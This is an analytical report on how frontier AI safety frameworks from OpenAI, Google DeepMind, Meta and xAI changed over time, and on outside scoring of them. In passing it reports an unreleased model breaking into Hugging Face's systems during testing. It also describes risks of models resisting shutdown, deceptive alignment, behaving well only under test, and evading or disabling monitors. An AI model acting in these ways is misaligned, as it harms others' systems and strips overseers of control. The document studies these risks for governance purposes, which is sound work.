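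Version 2 also covers significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally. It lists many more security practices, with regular outside audits of them. For each major deployment, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, what it found and why it decided to go ahead. In the Beta, it promised only to keep such records for the board and staff.

Version 2 appears stricter than the Beta at the Critical level. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and in April 2025 it had specified none. It wrote that it expected to update the Framework before any model reached that level. It did not update it before Astra, whose announcement links to the page for version 2. This does not strictly break a promise, because "expect" is only on the second level of Zhu's scale of obligation. The halt clause also does not require OpenAI to specify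 the safeguards in the Framework itself, so OpenAI could argue that the Astra announcement was enough, since it has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require.

### Who decides

In both versions, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and the board can reverse that decision. The Safety Advisory Group cannot block or delay a decision, and the company's leadership appoints its members.

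Version 2 did change how the board gets information. Under the Beta, the board would automatically receive a monthly report on risks and the documents behind decisions, and leadership would consult it about appointments to the advisory group. Version 2 drops these provisions and instead gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and the power to demand reports. The committee can learn as much as the old board could, but only if it knows when to ask. Employees can now request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and OpenAI now undertakes to investigate reported violations.

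The Beta also gave much of the daily work to a dedicated Preparedness team, which version 2 does not mention. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the *Financial Times* reported the team's disbandment in July 2026, but that OpenAI says the team remains. Disbanding the team would have contradicted the Beta but not version 2.

### Adjusting safeguards to a competitor's

The Beta had no relative-risk clause. Version 2 adds one in a section on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what already exists. If another developer produces a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other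 developer, and share information showing that it is more protective.

OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's model without safeguards raises the danger to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's current policy because they require OpenAI to justify lowering safeguards rather than to justify delay.

The main objection is that companies could use such clauses to justify weakening their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. OpenAI might decide that serious attackers will use the rival's model anyway, and lower its own figure to 60%. A third developer with the same clause could then choose 50%. Both would still be more protective than the rival, and each could believe that its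 own change made no meaningful difference. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it meets that condition, and it only has to share information about whether it is still more protective than the rival.

The clause is broader than it first appears in two ways. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, the clause applies when a competitor "releases" a dangerous system, but in the Framework itself the competitor only has to develop one. Also, whenever the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments as one of four factors, and that passage doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public. On a generous reading, the conditions in the marginal risk section still apply, but the text leaves room for OpenAI to take a competitor's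 weak safeguards into account without announcing it.

### Models derived from one below High

OpenAI often makes new models from existing ones. It can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation), train a model further on particular material (fine-tuning), or store a model's weights less precisely so that it runs more cheaply (quantization). Under a footnote in version 2, if the original model was below the High capability threshold, its derivatives "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly.

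OpenAI gives no reason for the footnote in either the change log or the announcement. It does say in the announcement that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests that can keep pace. That reasoning supports the exemption for a quantized model, which should be no more capable than the original.

The exemption is harder to defend for fine-tuning. In the Beta, OpenAI warned that fine-tuning could bring out more of a model's ability in a particular area of risk, and promised to test versions fine-tuned for misuse. The exemption is also somewhat circular, because the best evidence that a model has become more dangerous is usually a test result. Small gains can also add up. If a model scores 90% of the level that indicates High, and OpenAI fine-tunes it four times for a gain of 3% each time, the last version will be just above that level,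 although no single step looked significant.

Version 2 contains some protection against this. Tests of the original model should approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it, and OpenAI must reassess a model when it significantly changes how people can use it, such as by allowing customers to fine-tune it. So the footnote probably does little harm when the original model is far below the High threshold. The risk is greater when the model is just below the threshold, but the footnote applies equally to both cases.

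### Access for outside researchers and governments

In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. It also promised to have qualified independent auditors check its evaluations, on request or at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group.

Version 2 makes neither promise. OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model if it decides that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to outside tests of its safeguards. The advisory group may, but need not, seek independent expert opinions.

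OpenAI gave no reason for dropping the commitment on access. The change log has twelve entries, including one that records a lower priority for the yearly safety drills, but none covers access for researchers or governments. The removal is therefore a silent change by Zhu's definition. OpenAI may well have continued to give outsiders access, but nobody can now cite the Framework to hold the company to it.

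The new wording is weakest when OpenAI underestimates a model. If staff wrongly conclude that a model needs no deeper testing, version 2 does not require them to bring in outsiders who might correct the mistake. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

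### Persuasion

The Beta treated persuasion as seriously as biological weapons. A model was rated High if its output was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI wrote that a Critical model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

In version 2, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Framework. It argued that many of the problems persuasion poses need a society-wide response, and that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. Instead, it would rely on its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. None of these sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would withhold a model.

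Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds the argument unconvincing. He accepts that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion, but not with the Beta's Critical level, which no social response could hope to handle. He thinks even High is too dangerous for OpenAI to leave to others, and that the purpose of such a framework is to track risks "long before they become problems". (He also put OpenAI's reasoning to o3, one of the company's own models, which called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.)

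The last point is the hardest for OpenAI to answer, because the Research Categories exist for dangers that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Failing the criteria explains why persuasion is not a Tracked Category, but not why OpenAI dropped it completely instead of making it a Research Category. If nobody knows how to measure extreme persuasiveness, that is a reason to research it. OpenAI has since given harmful manipulation a section in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal compliance.

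### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons for urgent work on safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced the same day that it was rewriting the Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Axios adds that most of the Framework dates to 2023, which is true of its basic structure and some thresholds, but version 2 had replaced much of the rest.

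No version 3 of the Framework appears to exist yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company contains models during research, tests and monitors them in internal use, and protects against misuse after release. It is the fullest outline of OpenAI's current approach, but it does not replace the Framework.

OpenAI has described the new text only in general terms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it will bring together safeguards across training and deployment, and take better account of what future models can do and where they operate. This would fill a gap, because version 2 concentrates on deployment and has few definite rules for training below the Critical level.

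The practices OpenAI has already adopted are more exact than anything in version 2. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitoring system inspects the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. An auditor could use time-stamped logs to check whether staff followed the rule on pausing, but while the rule remains outside the Framework, OpenAI can drop it without revising the document.

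In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is working on a framework to codify the practice, which may or may not be the new Preparedness Framework. If that framework makes the documentation compulsory, OpenAI would have to justify a training run in writing even if the model had not reached a threshold, which version 2 does not require.

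The new text could also loosen the rules for models that reach the Critical threshold. Version 2 requires OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Once the Framework contains a Critical standard, OpenAI may continue developing any model that meets it. A demanding standard would be more useful than a halt with no stated conditions for resuming development. But if the standard is only as definite as "sufficiently minimize", OpenAI will have replaced a clear requirement to stop with its own judgement that it is safe to continue.

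## How the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI changed

Companies differ greatly in how fully they explain their revisions. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 rewrite has about 14,000 words, and Google DeepMind's explanation of its 2026 revision has about 360. Meta's explanation of its only revision has about 1,350, and xAI has never published an explanation of its revisions. Readers have to compare the old and new texts to find out what Google DeepMind or xAI changed.

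### The dangers Google DeepMind covers

Google DeepMind's version 1.0, from May 2024, set capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explained that future models might bring risks beyond those of existing models. Version 2.0, from February 2025, dealt with misuse and with deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, according to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) describes deceptive alignment as the worry that models might one day trick people into giving up control.

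Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably cause severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and gives no way to measure it, but it set a threshold for persuasion while research continued, which OpenAI could also have done.

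Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) drew attention to another addition, the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it. The framework treated this risk less forcefully than the news coverage suggested. Version 3.0 described two "illustrative" levels of the risk and set no conditions for accepting it at either level. A model would reach the first level if Google could not rule out that, without extra safeguards, it would seriously undermine human control. Google said it "may" then apply an automated monitor to the model's written reasoning. At the second level, such monitoring would no longer be enough, and Google proposed only further research.

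### What version 3.0 loosened

While version 3.0 widened the list of dangers, it also weakened several existing commitments. The older wording below comes from Zhu's corpus.

| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for faster AI research | Progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | As in 3.0 |
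| Safety case after release | "Will be updated through red-teaming" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | "May be updated" |
| Who approves a release | Three named councils | "The appropriate governance function" | As in 3.0 |
| Competitors' models | No provision | One factor in judging safeguards | As in 3.0 |

Google removed both the factor of two and the fixed comparison period from its research threshold, so the baseline can now rise. Suppose that AI research kept a steady pace from 2020 to 2024, then ran at 1.5 times that pace in 2025 and 2.1 times in 2026. Under version 2.0, Google would compare 2026 with the steady years and get a factor of 2.1, which would reach the threshold. Under version 3.0, it could compare 2026 with 2025 and get a factor of 1.4, which it might not consider substantial. The years were part of the old rule, though Google could argue that the "e.g." made the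 factor of two only an example. Anthropic and OpenAI both still give a number for this threshold.

A smaller edit to the same sentence may matter more. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research this much, while version 3.0 covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. Google said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. It recommends stronger protection for the weights of a model at this level, but under the new wording a model reaches the level only after it has sped up research. Google's "alert thresholds", which should give a warning before a model reaches a level, reduce this problem.

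Google must approve a safety case before it releases a model that is past a threshold. Suppose it releases such a model on the argument that every known jailbreak fails, and testers later find a new one. Version 2.0 required Google to update the argument, but version 3.0 lets Google decide whether to. Google must still submit any material update for internal review. Version 3.0 also replaces version 2.0's list of the kinds of information Google would draw on after release with the phrase "post-market monitoring".

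Replacing the three councils with an unnamed "governance function" means outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who approves a release, or whether those people answer to the team that wants to ship the model. The governance section of version 3.1 mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no body or officer. The reorganisation itself may have been sensible, since large companies often make such changes.

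The relative-risk clause is the most important addition. When Google judges whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google says, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Google's clause has none of the conditions that OpenAI attached to its own. Google gives the example of a rival with less effective safeguards, but it doesn't promise to keep its own safeguards more effective than its rivals'. However, competitors' models are only one of several factors, and Google must still conclude that the risk is acceptable.

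A similar clause covers the security of model weights. Google recommends a security level for each threshold, but it may accept a lower level if other developers apply that level to comparable models. This clause may have more effect than the one on misuse, because security is the only test Google must meet to develop a model further. Its safeguards against misuse have to be adequate only before it releases a model externally. If every rival protected its weights badly, Google could do the same and keep developing a model past the threshold for biological weapons without breaking its framework.

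### What version 3.1 tightened and loosened

Zhu counts 17 commitments that became weaker or disappeared in version 3.0, 7 that became stronger and 8 that were new. In version 3.1, more commitments became stronger (10) than weaker (6), and 11 were new.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and its definition is nearly identical to the first illustrative level for misalignment in version 3.0. When a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, Google will now regularly assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and will apply safeguards such as monitoring if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. The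 earlier wording was "may" rather than "will". However, Google can accept the risk without such safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The new version drops the second misalignment level, for models that can undermine human control even when someone monitors their outputs. That level had no safeguards attached, but its inclusion was an acknowledgement that monitoring might one day fail.

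Google's security recommendations also became stricter. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google raised its recommendation from level 2 to a new "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. Possible measures include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks and staff ready to respond to incidents at any hour. A year earlier, Anthropic had loosened its ASL-3 standard by excluding more kinds of insider from the threats it covers.

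Version 3.1 also improves Google's test for acceptable risk. Under version 3.0, the risk from a model past a threshold was acceptable "if, for example", its safeguards and security met the stated conditions, so Google could have accepted it on other grounds. Version 3.1 deletes "for example", which makes those conditions the test.

Some edits in version 3.1 went the other way:

- Version 3.0 called for a new risk assessment whenever an updated model had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 adds a second condition: Google must also believe that the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.
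- Google may now skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk.
- Google used to promise to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises to review it.

The first of these is the most serious, because a company usually needs the assessment to know whether its earlier reasons still hold. Google partly addresses this by checking general benchmarks after each round of further training, and it may run lighter versions of its danger tests. The third is harmless, since a yearly rewrite for its own sake would help nobody. The changelog covers at most the first two, in the line that version 3.1 has "more detail on our risk management process".

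A change in the rules for internal use is harder to classify as stricter or looser. For models that speed up AI research, version 3.0 required a review before "large scale" internal deployment, and version 3.1 requires one before "high-risk" internal deployment, such as using the model to build security systems or to automate research. The new rule covers a small team that lets a model rewrite the company's access controls, but probably not thousands of employees who use the same model to summarise documents. This ties reviews more closely to risk, but it relies on Google to recognise which uses are dangerous.

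Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's web page on the subject, lists version 3.1 as the current text.

### Meta's rule for high-risk models

Meta rates the risk of each frontier model as moderate or lower, high, or critical. In February 2025, version 1.1 of its framework listed "Do not release" for high-risk models. Version 2, published in April 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lists "Deploy with mitigations" instead. Meta disclosed the change in its change log, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous".

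The change is smaller than the two labels suggest. Under version 1.1, Meta also had to reduce the risk of a high-risk model to moderate levels, which would have had little point if it could never release the model afterwards. But the same version stated flatly that Meta "will not release the frontier AI externally" if evaluations put it at the high threshold. This was a ban if the rating described the model before safeguards, but if it described the model after safeguards, Meta could lower the rating and release it. Version 2 removes the ambiguity. Meta now assigns the rating before safeguards, and may deploy a high-risk model once it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

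In return, Meta has to produce more evidence. For chemical and biological risks, it will not deploy a high-risk model externally without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards withstand deliberate attack. Zhu therefore codes the change as a weakening but flags it as mixed.

Meta even gives numbers for one test, BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. A model above the moderate level must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical portfolio. Out of 100 such questions, a user who simply asks may get harmful answers to 20. If the second figure means that 40 questions must withstand every attack, a skilled attacker could still get answers to the other 60. If it means that each attack must fail 40% of the time, someone who combines several attacks might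 get more than 60. Meta says it may raise the figures where the danger is greater, and it has other safeguards, but the standard is still low for a model that Meta must have reduced to moderate risk. Because Meta gives numbers, outsiders can see that the standard is low, which they could not do with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

The cybersecurity test has a more cautious trigger. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and measures pass@10, the chance that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten attempts. If this reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high and delays deployment until it has run harder tests. A model that solves a challenge in just 13% of attempts would reach the trigger, because its chance of failing all ten is only about 25% (0.87^10). The harder tests include breaking into a realistic company network without setting off its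 standard defences. A single complete success can be enough for a high rating.

The critical level is less well drafted. A model can be rated critical if it is uniquely able to make a catastrophic scenario possible and Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Yet Meta says its ratings measure risk before mitigation, and it will deploy a critical model only with sufficient mitigations. To deploy such a model, Meta would presumably have to change the context, for example by giving the model to far fewer people. The document also has two standards for continuing to develop a critical model. The table of thresholds requires the risks to be "within acceptable levels", while the main text sets the stricter standard that Meta must have reduced them to moderate or lower. Meta also promises to protect the weights of a critical model only as far as is "technically feasible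 and commercially practicable", a limit that the rule for high-risk models does not have.

### Meta's new commitments

Zhu finds 57 new commitments in version 2, more than in any other revision in the corpus. Of the existing commitments, 11 became weaker and 13 stronger, so the overall result depends mostly on how an assessor counts the new ones.

Many of the additions concern disclosure. Meta will publish a preparedness report with each new frontier model it releases, whether or not it publishes the weights. The report must describe the tests, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, what access outside testers had, the safeguards and the reasons for release. It must also mention any sign that training has taught the model to obscure its reasoning. Meta will explain its redactions where it can do so without undue risk. It will make a preliminary assessment before it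 tries a more capable model on a small share of its users. It also commits to assessing the risk from models it uses internally, but it will share summaries with the authorities only "as appropriate".

The new version also specifies who is responsible, which is the kind of information Google DeepMind removed from its own framework. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process, and a Director of Alignment and Risk carries it out and reports to that officer. Either can demand more tests or stronger safeguards. But the two are not independent of each other, and the Chief AI Officer also approves each deployment, so nobody outside that chain has a stated power to refuse a deployment.

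Meta's largest substantive addition is loss of control, which it now treats as a catastrophic risk alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta looks for failures of the controls that would have to break before a disaster could happen, and names two. It doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow if people lost control of an AI system.

Meta could lose the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment if models learned to recognise tests and behave well only in them, or if AI research moved so fast that new abilities appeared before the company could test for them. Suppose an evaluation takes six weeks and important new abilities appear every eight. If AI tools cut that interval to four weeks, Meta would fall behind. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI base their AI research thresholds on the pace of progress or on how much of a researcher's work AI can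 do. Meta's scenario also depends on its own capacity to test, so the company could respond by slowing development or evaluating faster.

The other is the ability to monitor a model in operation. Meta distinguishes a model that disables its monitors from one that evades them by adapting its behaviour, because the first needs technical access and the second needs only an understanding of what the monitors look for. Google DeepMind's new level for stealth covers much the same behaviour. Meta's text is stricter on this point, because it classes the failure as a catastrophic outcome, with all the consequences that follow from a high rating, while Google DeepMind classes the harm as significant, which is below its critical levels.

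Meta also edited its framework without changing the version number, replacing the file for version 1.1 in March 2025. The original covered models that match or exceed the abilities of the leading models, while the edited text covered only those that exceed them. The edit also made release depend on whether a model contributes to a "threat scenario" instead of a "catastrophic outcome". This probably tightened the rule, because a threat scenario is a path towards a catastrophe, and a model can contribute to the scenario even if the catastrophe never happens. Zhu considers both edits material.

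### xAI's five versions

xAI published two drafts in February 2025, ten days apart, and then new versions in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. Zhu's counts for the four revisions are as follows.

| Revision | Weaker or removed | Stronger | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

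In total, xAI strengthened 23 commitments and added 22, against 43 that it weakened or removed. The December 2025 revision made the text stricter on balance, though it was small. Zhu's paper gives the strengthenings only as totals and quotes none of them, so two well-documented losses can make xAI's record look more one-sided than it is. (The coding sheet released with the paper has the wording of each one.)

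xAI first dropped a commitment in August 2025. Its February draft had committed it to external red-team testing of its safeguards, in which outsiders try to defeat them as an attacker would. Zhu codes the August replacement as weaker because of who does the testing. A company's own staff can be excellent testers, but they may share the assumptions of the people who built the safeguards, and they have less freedom to report that a product is not ready.

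The second loss was xAI's numerical limit for deploying a model. Until June 2026, a model needed a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. This limit was lenient, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would have passed. xAI had also said it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. The June version instead applies "a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk" and to the overall risk, with a margin of security in both cases. The term "systemic risk" comes from EU law.

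The new criterion is broader, because an honest model could still help someone make a weapon, but it is much harder to check. Under the old rule, an outsider could run the benchmark and show that a model with a rate of 55% should not have been deployed. Now xAI could decide that 55% was acceptable given its other safeguards, without violating the criterion. xAI could have adopted the broader criterion and kept the numerical limit as a minimum requirement.

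xAI's silence about its reasons makes both changes harder to judge. External testing might have moved to another document, or MASK might have turned out to be a poor measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which also looks at how revisions affected companies' scores, makes the general point that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. In one case xAI even edited a version within two days of publishing it. It removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, from the list of organisations with which it had identified topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu does not count this as material because no commitment changed, but a reader who had relied on the institute's involvement would have wanted to know.

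### How the three records compare

Google DeepMind's framework became looser in 2025 with version 3.0 and stricter in 2026 with version 3.1, but all four changes in the table for version 3.0 remain in version 3.1. Version 3.1 is therefore a clearer improvement on version 3.0 than on version 2.0. Since version 2.0, the framework has gained definite rules on misalignment and better security, but it has lost a fixed research threshold and the duty to keep safety cases up to date.

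Of the three companies, Meta has the best case for saying its framework became stricter. It dropped a ban that may never have been absolute and took on dozens of duties, many of them specific enough for an outsider to check. A reader who thinks a framework's main purpose is to stop the release of dangerous models could still reasonably prefer version 1.1. On the available evidence, xAI's framework seems to have become looser, mainly because the company dropped its clearest test and its promise of outside testers.

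Google DeepMind and xAI each replaced a number with a judgement, while Meta added numbers. All three revised their frameworks while models were improving quickly, so the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities cannot fully explain why Google DeepMind and xAI chose vaguer wording.

The five developers with a single labelled version (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) have no comparable record. Zhu searched company pages, announcements and Internet Archive copies for later versions and found none. Magic did replace its file once, within three weeks of publication, to update the scores of other companies' models that it cites to justify its threshold. It did not change the threshold, a score of 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

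## Scores and grades from outside assessors

Comparing two versions of a framework shows which promises changed, but it doesn't give the whole framework a score. Several groups outside the companies have tried to do that, using a percentage or a school grade. They mostly aim to measure how good the frameworks are at a given moment, so measuring change requires comparing one round of scores with the next.

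### The Alaga rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), all at GovAI, proposed one of the earliest methods in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They wrote it when only a few companies had a framework, partly so that regulators could practise judging such documents before any law required them to. Graders consider seven criteria, using 21 more specific indicators as a guide.

| Group | Criterion | What the grader considers |
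|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it |
| | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet |
| | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them |
| | Empowerment | Whether the staff who carry it out have the power to do so |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
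| | External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework |

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F, including E. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means that the framework meets the core of the criterion but the effort falls just short. An F means that almost every part needs work.

Graders are not supposed to judge credibility by what other companies do. Alaga and colleagues point out that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. A company could therefore follow every practice that experts now recommend and still get a poor grade.

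"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to do the grading. Independent researchers could fill in a survey. In a Delphi study, the graders would also meet to discuss their reasons and could then change their grades. An auditor could grade the framework after seeing confidential information and talking to key staff. An audit is by far the best way to grade adherence, because graders can learn little from a public document about whether a safety team can really overrule a product team.

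The rubric measures more than stringency, and its separate grades show when a change strengthens a framework in one respect and weakens it in another. If Alder let its own staff run the novice trial instead of an independent laboratory, its grade for external scrutiny would fall, but its grade for feasibility might rise because the trial would be easier to arrange. When Anthropic made its pause promise conditional, a grader might have lowered its grade for credibility and raised its grade for compliance, since the company is more likely to keep the new promise.

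The rubric would miss many smaller changes. Alaga and colleagues concede that graders may find it hard to tell neighbouring grades apart, so softening one "will" to "may" would usually change no grades. They also doubt that all seven criteria matter equally but give them no weights, so there is no agreed way to combine a rise in one grade with a fall in another. They illustrated the method with sample grades for five unnamed frameworks and did not grade any real ones.

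### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, did grade real ones. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

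- Risk identification covers how a company finds known and unknown dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds that put this into practice.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it and what the public learns.

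Each criterion has a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the practice, 25% if it covers the practice partially and in little detail, 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% if only minor gaps remain. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions and a second gave those for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

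| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
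| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best provision among the twelve on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so a typical company could close much of its shortfall by making commitments that others have already made. The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt risk committees and internal audits like those at banks or airlines but have mostly chosen not to, whereas good methods of risk analysis for frontier AI may not exist yet.

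Some of the best provisions come from companies that don't build the most capable models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. G42, for example, gets 90% for its risk committee and 90% for its commitment to annual external audits. The leading developers could copy these provisions. It may also be easier to make an ambitious promise if you are unlikely ever to have a model dangerous enough to test it. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The study discloses this.)

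None of the twelve frameworks scores above 10% on searching for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control is 6%.

SaferAI deliberately chose an aspirational standard from industries with decades of experience, so 34% is not a failing mark in the usual sense. The score measures whether a framework contains a practice, and how firmly and fully, but not whether the practice is good. If Alder raised its trigger from twice the search-engine group's score to ten times, its framework would be far looser, but its SaferAI score for having a clearly defined threshold might not change. SaferAI's totals therefore measure the strength and detail of the commitments much better than where the thresholds lie.

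### How criterion scores become a total

SaferAI gives each criterion a weight according to how important it thinks the practice is. Imagine a dimension with only four criteria, weighted at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, on which Alder scores 50, 25, 10 and 0. Its score for the dimension is:

0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 29.5%

If Alder scores 20% in each of the other three dimensions, its total is (29.5 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4, or about 22.4%. Suppose Alder then softens the commitment behind the first criterion from "will" to "may", and its score on that criterion drops from 50 to 25. The dimension's score falls from 29.5% to 19.5%, and the total falls to about 19.9%.

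With 65 criteria, an average criterion makes up about 1.5% of the total, so the same drop from 50 to 25 would lower a company's total by only about 0.4 of a percentage point. A company could weaken one of its most important promises, add detail elsewhere and end up with the same total.

The weights also affect which company ranks first. Anthropic's total is the average of 26, 21, 41 and 49, which is 34%, and it beats OpenAI's 33% only because of its governance score. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. A reader who cares most about safeguards and thresholds could reasonably rank OpenAI first, or could still choose Anthropic because strong governance makes a company more likely to keep its other promises.

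### Re-scoring xAI and Google DeepMind

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was still assessing them, so its researchers scored the promises in both versions with the same criteria. Several scores were lower for the revised versions.

| Revision | What changed | Criteria on which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | No more commitment to outside testing of safeguards | Third-party verification of safeguards; third-party replication of tests; external auditors |
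| | "May" in place of "would" | Third-party verification; escalation procedures; sharing information with outside bodies |
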